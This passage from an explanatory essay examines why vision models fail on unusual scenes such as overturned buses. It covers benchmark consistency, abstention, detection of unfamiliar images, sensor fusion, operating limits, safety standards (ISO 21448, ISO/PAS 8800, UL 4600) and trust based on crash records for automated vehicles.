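This measure is strict. A model that gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right scores only one third for that family, because most sets of four tries at the question it got wrong one time include the wrong answer.

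| Model | Single tries correct | Consistency, all questions | Consistency, maths and algorithms | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

These five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% for consistency. If errors had been scattered at random, a model with 97% accuracy would have scored about 61% for consistency (0.97 to the 16th power), so the errors tended to fall on the same questions. For the average model, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions it got wrong all six times.

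An AI model that sorted the errors by cause attributed 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models to visual perception, and a second one put the share at 72%. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Partly hidden objects played a role in 16% of cases where a model failed a question. More reasoning helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on maths and algorithms but by only 3.1 on vision.

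People also did best on vision and worst on maths and algorithms, while models did the reverse. Someone who judges a model by which questions feel easy will therefore overestimate it most on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) shows that a better overall score doesn't guarantee better perception of every kind. GPT-6-Astra came first outright in 11 of the benchmark's 21 visual abilities but was behind a weaker model in others, including colour perception.

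*Humanity's First Exam* doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models failed. It also doesn't systematically test unusual poses.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation makes rare scenes cheap. Testers who need 299 overturned buses can render them, and a guided search like that of Alcorn and colleagues can find the worst poses. But a list of failures isn't an estimate of risk. The total risk is a sum over kinds of scene $s$:

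$$R = \sum_s P(s)\; P(\text{error}\mid s)\; P(\text{harm}\mid \text{error}, s)$$

Rendered images can help estimate only how often the model errs in a given kind of scene. Testers need records of real roads to estimate how often such scenes occur. Whether an error leads to harm depends on the rest of the car, so testers need to simulate the whole system to estimate that risk.

The number of possible scenes also makes testing difficult. Ten poses, ten backgrounds, ten kinds of occlusion and ten lighting conditions make 10,000 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take 299 pictures per combination, or about 3 million in total. A computer can render that many, but 299 pictures of the same digital bus wouldn't show how a model handles other buses. Developers who retrain a model on the failures they find also need new scenes for the next test, since the model may have learned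 the old ones. A search also can't find failures in kinds of scenes that nobody thought to include.

### Letting a model decline to answer

A model could also withhold its prediction when its confidence is below a threshold, and leave the decision to a person or a cautious fallback such as slowing down. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction. It would have caught many of Inception-v3's errors on random poses, because most had low confidence, but it would have missed the school bus that the network classified as a punching bag with high confidence.

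Abstention works only if a model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. The vehicle classifier in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) partly met this condition. On pictures unlike its training data, it became much worse at recognising minivans, and the share of minivans on which it abstained rose from 2.4% to 25%, though the samples were small.

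Other results are less encouraging. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that, as test data became less like the training data, abstention stopped separating easy cases from hard ones and classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, models that abstained on their least confident 10% of cases gained accuracy at first. The gain shrank to zero as the images became more degraded, and abstaining made the most overconfident models less accurate.

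Confidence can also depend on the background. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP on pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest class scores, and this gap changed when they changed the background behind the same bird. They then set a confidence threshold so that the models would answer about 80% of the time. For the worst-affected combination of bird and background, the share of pictures answered was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share, depending on the model.

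Using the highest class score alone reduced this difference to between 4 and 6 points, but the models then made more errors on the pictures they answered. On a second collection, with 60 categories in six contexts, the same change raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. So no measure of confidence worked best everywhere.

When an object is in an unusual pose, a background that fits the wrong answer may make a model more confident in that answer, as snow may have done for the overturned bus.

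### Detecting unfamiliar images

A separate program can check whether an image is unfamiliar before anyone relies on the label the vision model gives it. *OODBench* (2026) distinguishes images of new categories from images of familiar categories under changed conditions, and notes that researchers have traditionally focused on new categories. An overturned bus belongs to a familiar category, so a program that detects new categories well may not flag it.

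The usual measure of programs that detect unfamiliar images is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. According to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), most methods scored only 54% to 59% when the images showed familiar categories and differed slightly from the training set. For larger differences, the best methods reached 85% to 87%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that success depended heavily on the combination of method and network. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector will work as well on a new model as it did on the old one.

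Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because unusual scenes are rare. If it flagged nine of the ten unusual poses among 10,000 images and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. A car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. But suppressing alarms is also dangerous, as Uber's delay before emergency braking showed.

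Programs that look for strange objects on the road have improved quickly. On one part of a standard test, *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.6%, compared with 49.1% for a method from 2022, although the new method is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that such tests usually score only the road and pavement, so they don't count false alarms in the sky, trees or buildings. The tests also mostly cover unknown objects. *DriveOSS* (2026), a new dataset with 3D data, includes cardboard boxes, shopping carts and backpacks. Of the examples it lists, fallen signs come closest to a familiar object in an unusual pose.

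### Adding other sensors

Lidar and radar measure where things are without having to recognise them. A camera may barely distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, as in a fatal crash that Alcorn and colleagues mention, but the lorry still reflects laser pulses.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether the two fail together. Let $C$ mean that the camera system misses an object and $L$ that the lidar system does:

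$$P(C \text{ and } L) = P(C)\,P(L\mid C)$$

If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one in ten overturned vehicles, and their failures are unrelated, one in 100 will be missed by both. If the lidar system misses half of the vehicles that the camera system misses, that rises to one in 20. Their failures can be related because heavy rain can affect both sensors at once. The programs that label their data may also have learned from recordings of the same ordinary traffic, in which nearly every vehicle was upright.

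Distance measurements help most if a car can respond to a solid object without relying on its label, which Uber's test car could not do. But they don't show whether a bus has its red lights on.

Adding a second image model is a weaker safeguard than adding a different kind of sensor, because both models can fail on the same input. In one family of four spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they came from three companies. Few models failed the other three questions.

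### Limiting where a system operates

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive, which might include only certain streets, speeds and weather. Keeping the system on familiar streets should reduce errors caused by unfamiliar backgrounds, like those in the camera-trap study. But it can't exclude overturned vehicles, since a crash can happen on any street.

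Lower speeds help even if recognition doesn't improve. With the braking limits of Uber's test car, halving the speed from 20 to 10 metres per second cuts the stopping distance from 42 metres to about 14. The slower car also has far more time to get a better view of a strange object.

A system must also tell when it has left its permitted conditions. The start of heavy fog may be easy to detect, but detecting that a row of cones closes a lane is another recognition problem, and Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do this.

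### What safety standards require

Three documents cover much of this ground for automated vehicles. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with harm from a system working as designed. A vision model that mislabels an overturned bus hasn't broken down, so older standards for faulty equipment don't cover the mistake well. ISO 21448 requires developers to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they know about, and show through testing that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, by criteria they choose and justify themselves.

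Under ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI components in road vehicles, developers must set safety requirements for the component, check that the training and test data are adequate for those requirements, and keep monitoring the component in use. If the car has to recognise overturned vehicles, a training set with almost none would clearly be inadequate.

Under UL 4600, a developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists hazards and weaknesses that the argument has to address, but it doesn't require a particular technology or a driving test.

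None of the three sets a maximum failure rate for unusual poses or requires a network to recognise objects as people do. A developer can use a network that misses many overturned buses and still comply if the rest of the car makes those failures safe enough. This seems reasonable, but compliance is then only as convincing as the developer's evidence. If the evidence on overturned vehicles is ten successful tests, the 26% bound applies here too.

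### Trusting a system by its record

A system can be safer than people overall and still fail where people wouldn't. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, 10 of them involving overturned or oddly placed vehicles. An automated fleet has 200 over the same distance, 40 of them in such scenes. The fleet has four times as many crashes in strange scenes but 800 fewer overall, so refusing to use it because its mistakes look stupid would leave more people injured.

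Waymo's injury-crash figures suggest that this happens in practice. *Humanity's First Exam* has a milder example. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the five best models were more accurate than a typical person on a single try, but the models still missed some questions that people find easy.

Trust of this kind doesn't require knowing how the system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and passengers don't know how a taxi driver's brain recognises a bus. Mistakes that differ from people's can even be useful. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that a classifier can be more accurate than people overall and still make consistently different mistakes. Combining its answers with people's gave better results than people alone, AI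 alone or several AI models together.

But a safety record applies to the conditions and software that produced it. A new city, a major software update or a change in the roads the cars use can make it less relevant. The rarest and worst outcomes also take a long time to show up in a record. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so cars as safe as the average driver would be expected to have only about three deaths over the 270 million miles in Waymo's analysis. That is too few to compare fatal crash rates precisely, even when the difference in injuries is clear.

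Knowing how a vision system recognizes objects is most useful when the system is new and has no performance record. If its detectors work only at familiar angles, testers should render vehicles on their sides and from below. If it relies on backgrounds, they should keep the vehicle the same and change the road. Testers can use the explanation to decide where to look for failures, but only test results can justify trusting the system under those conditions.
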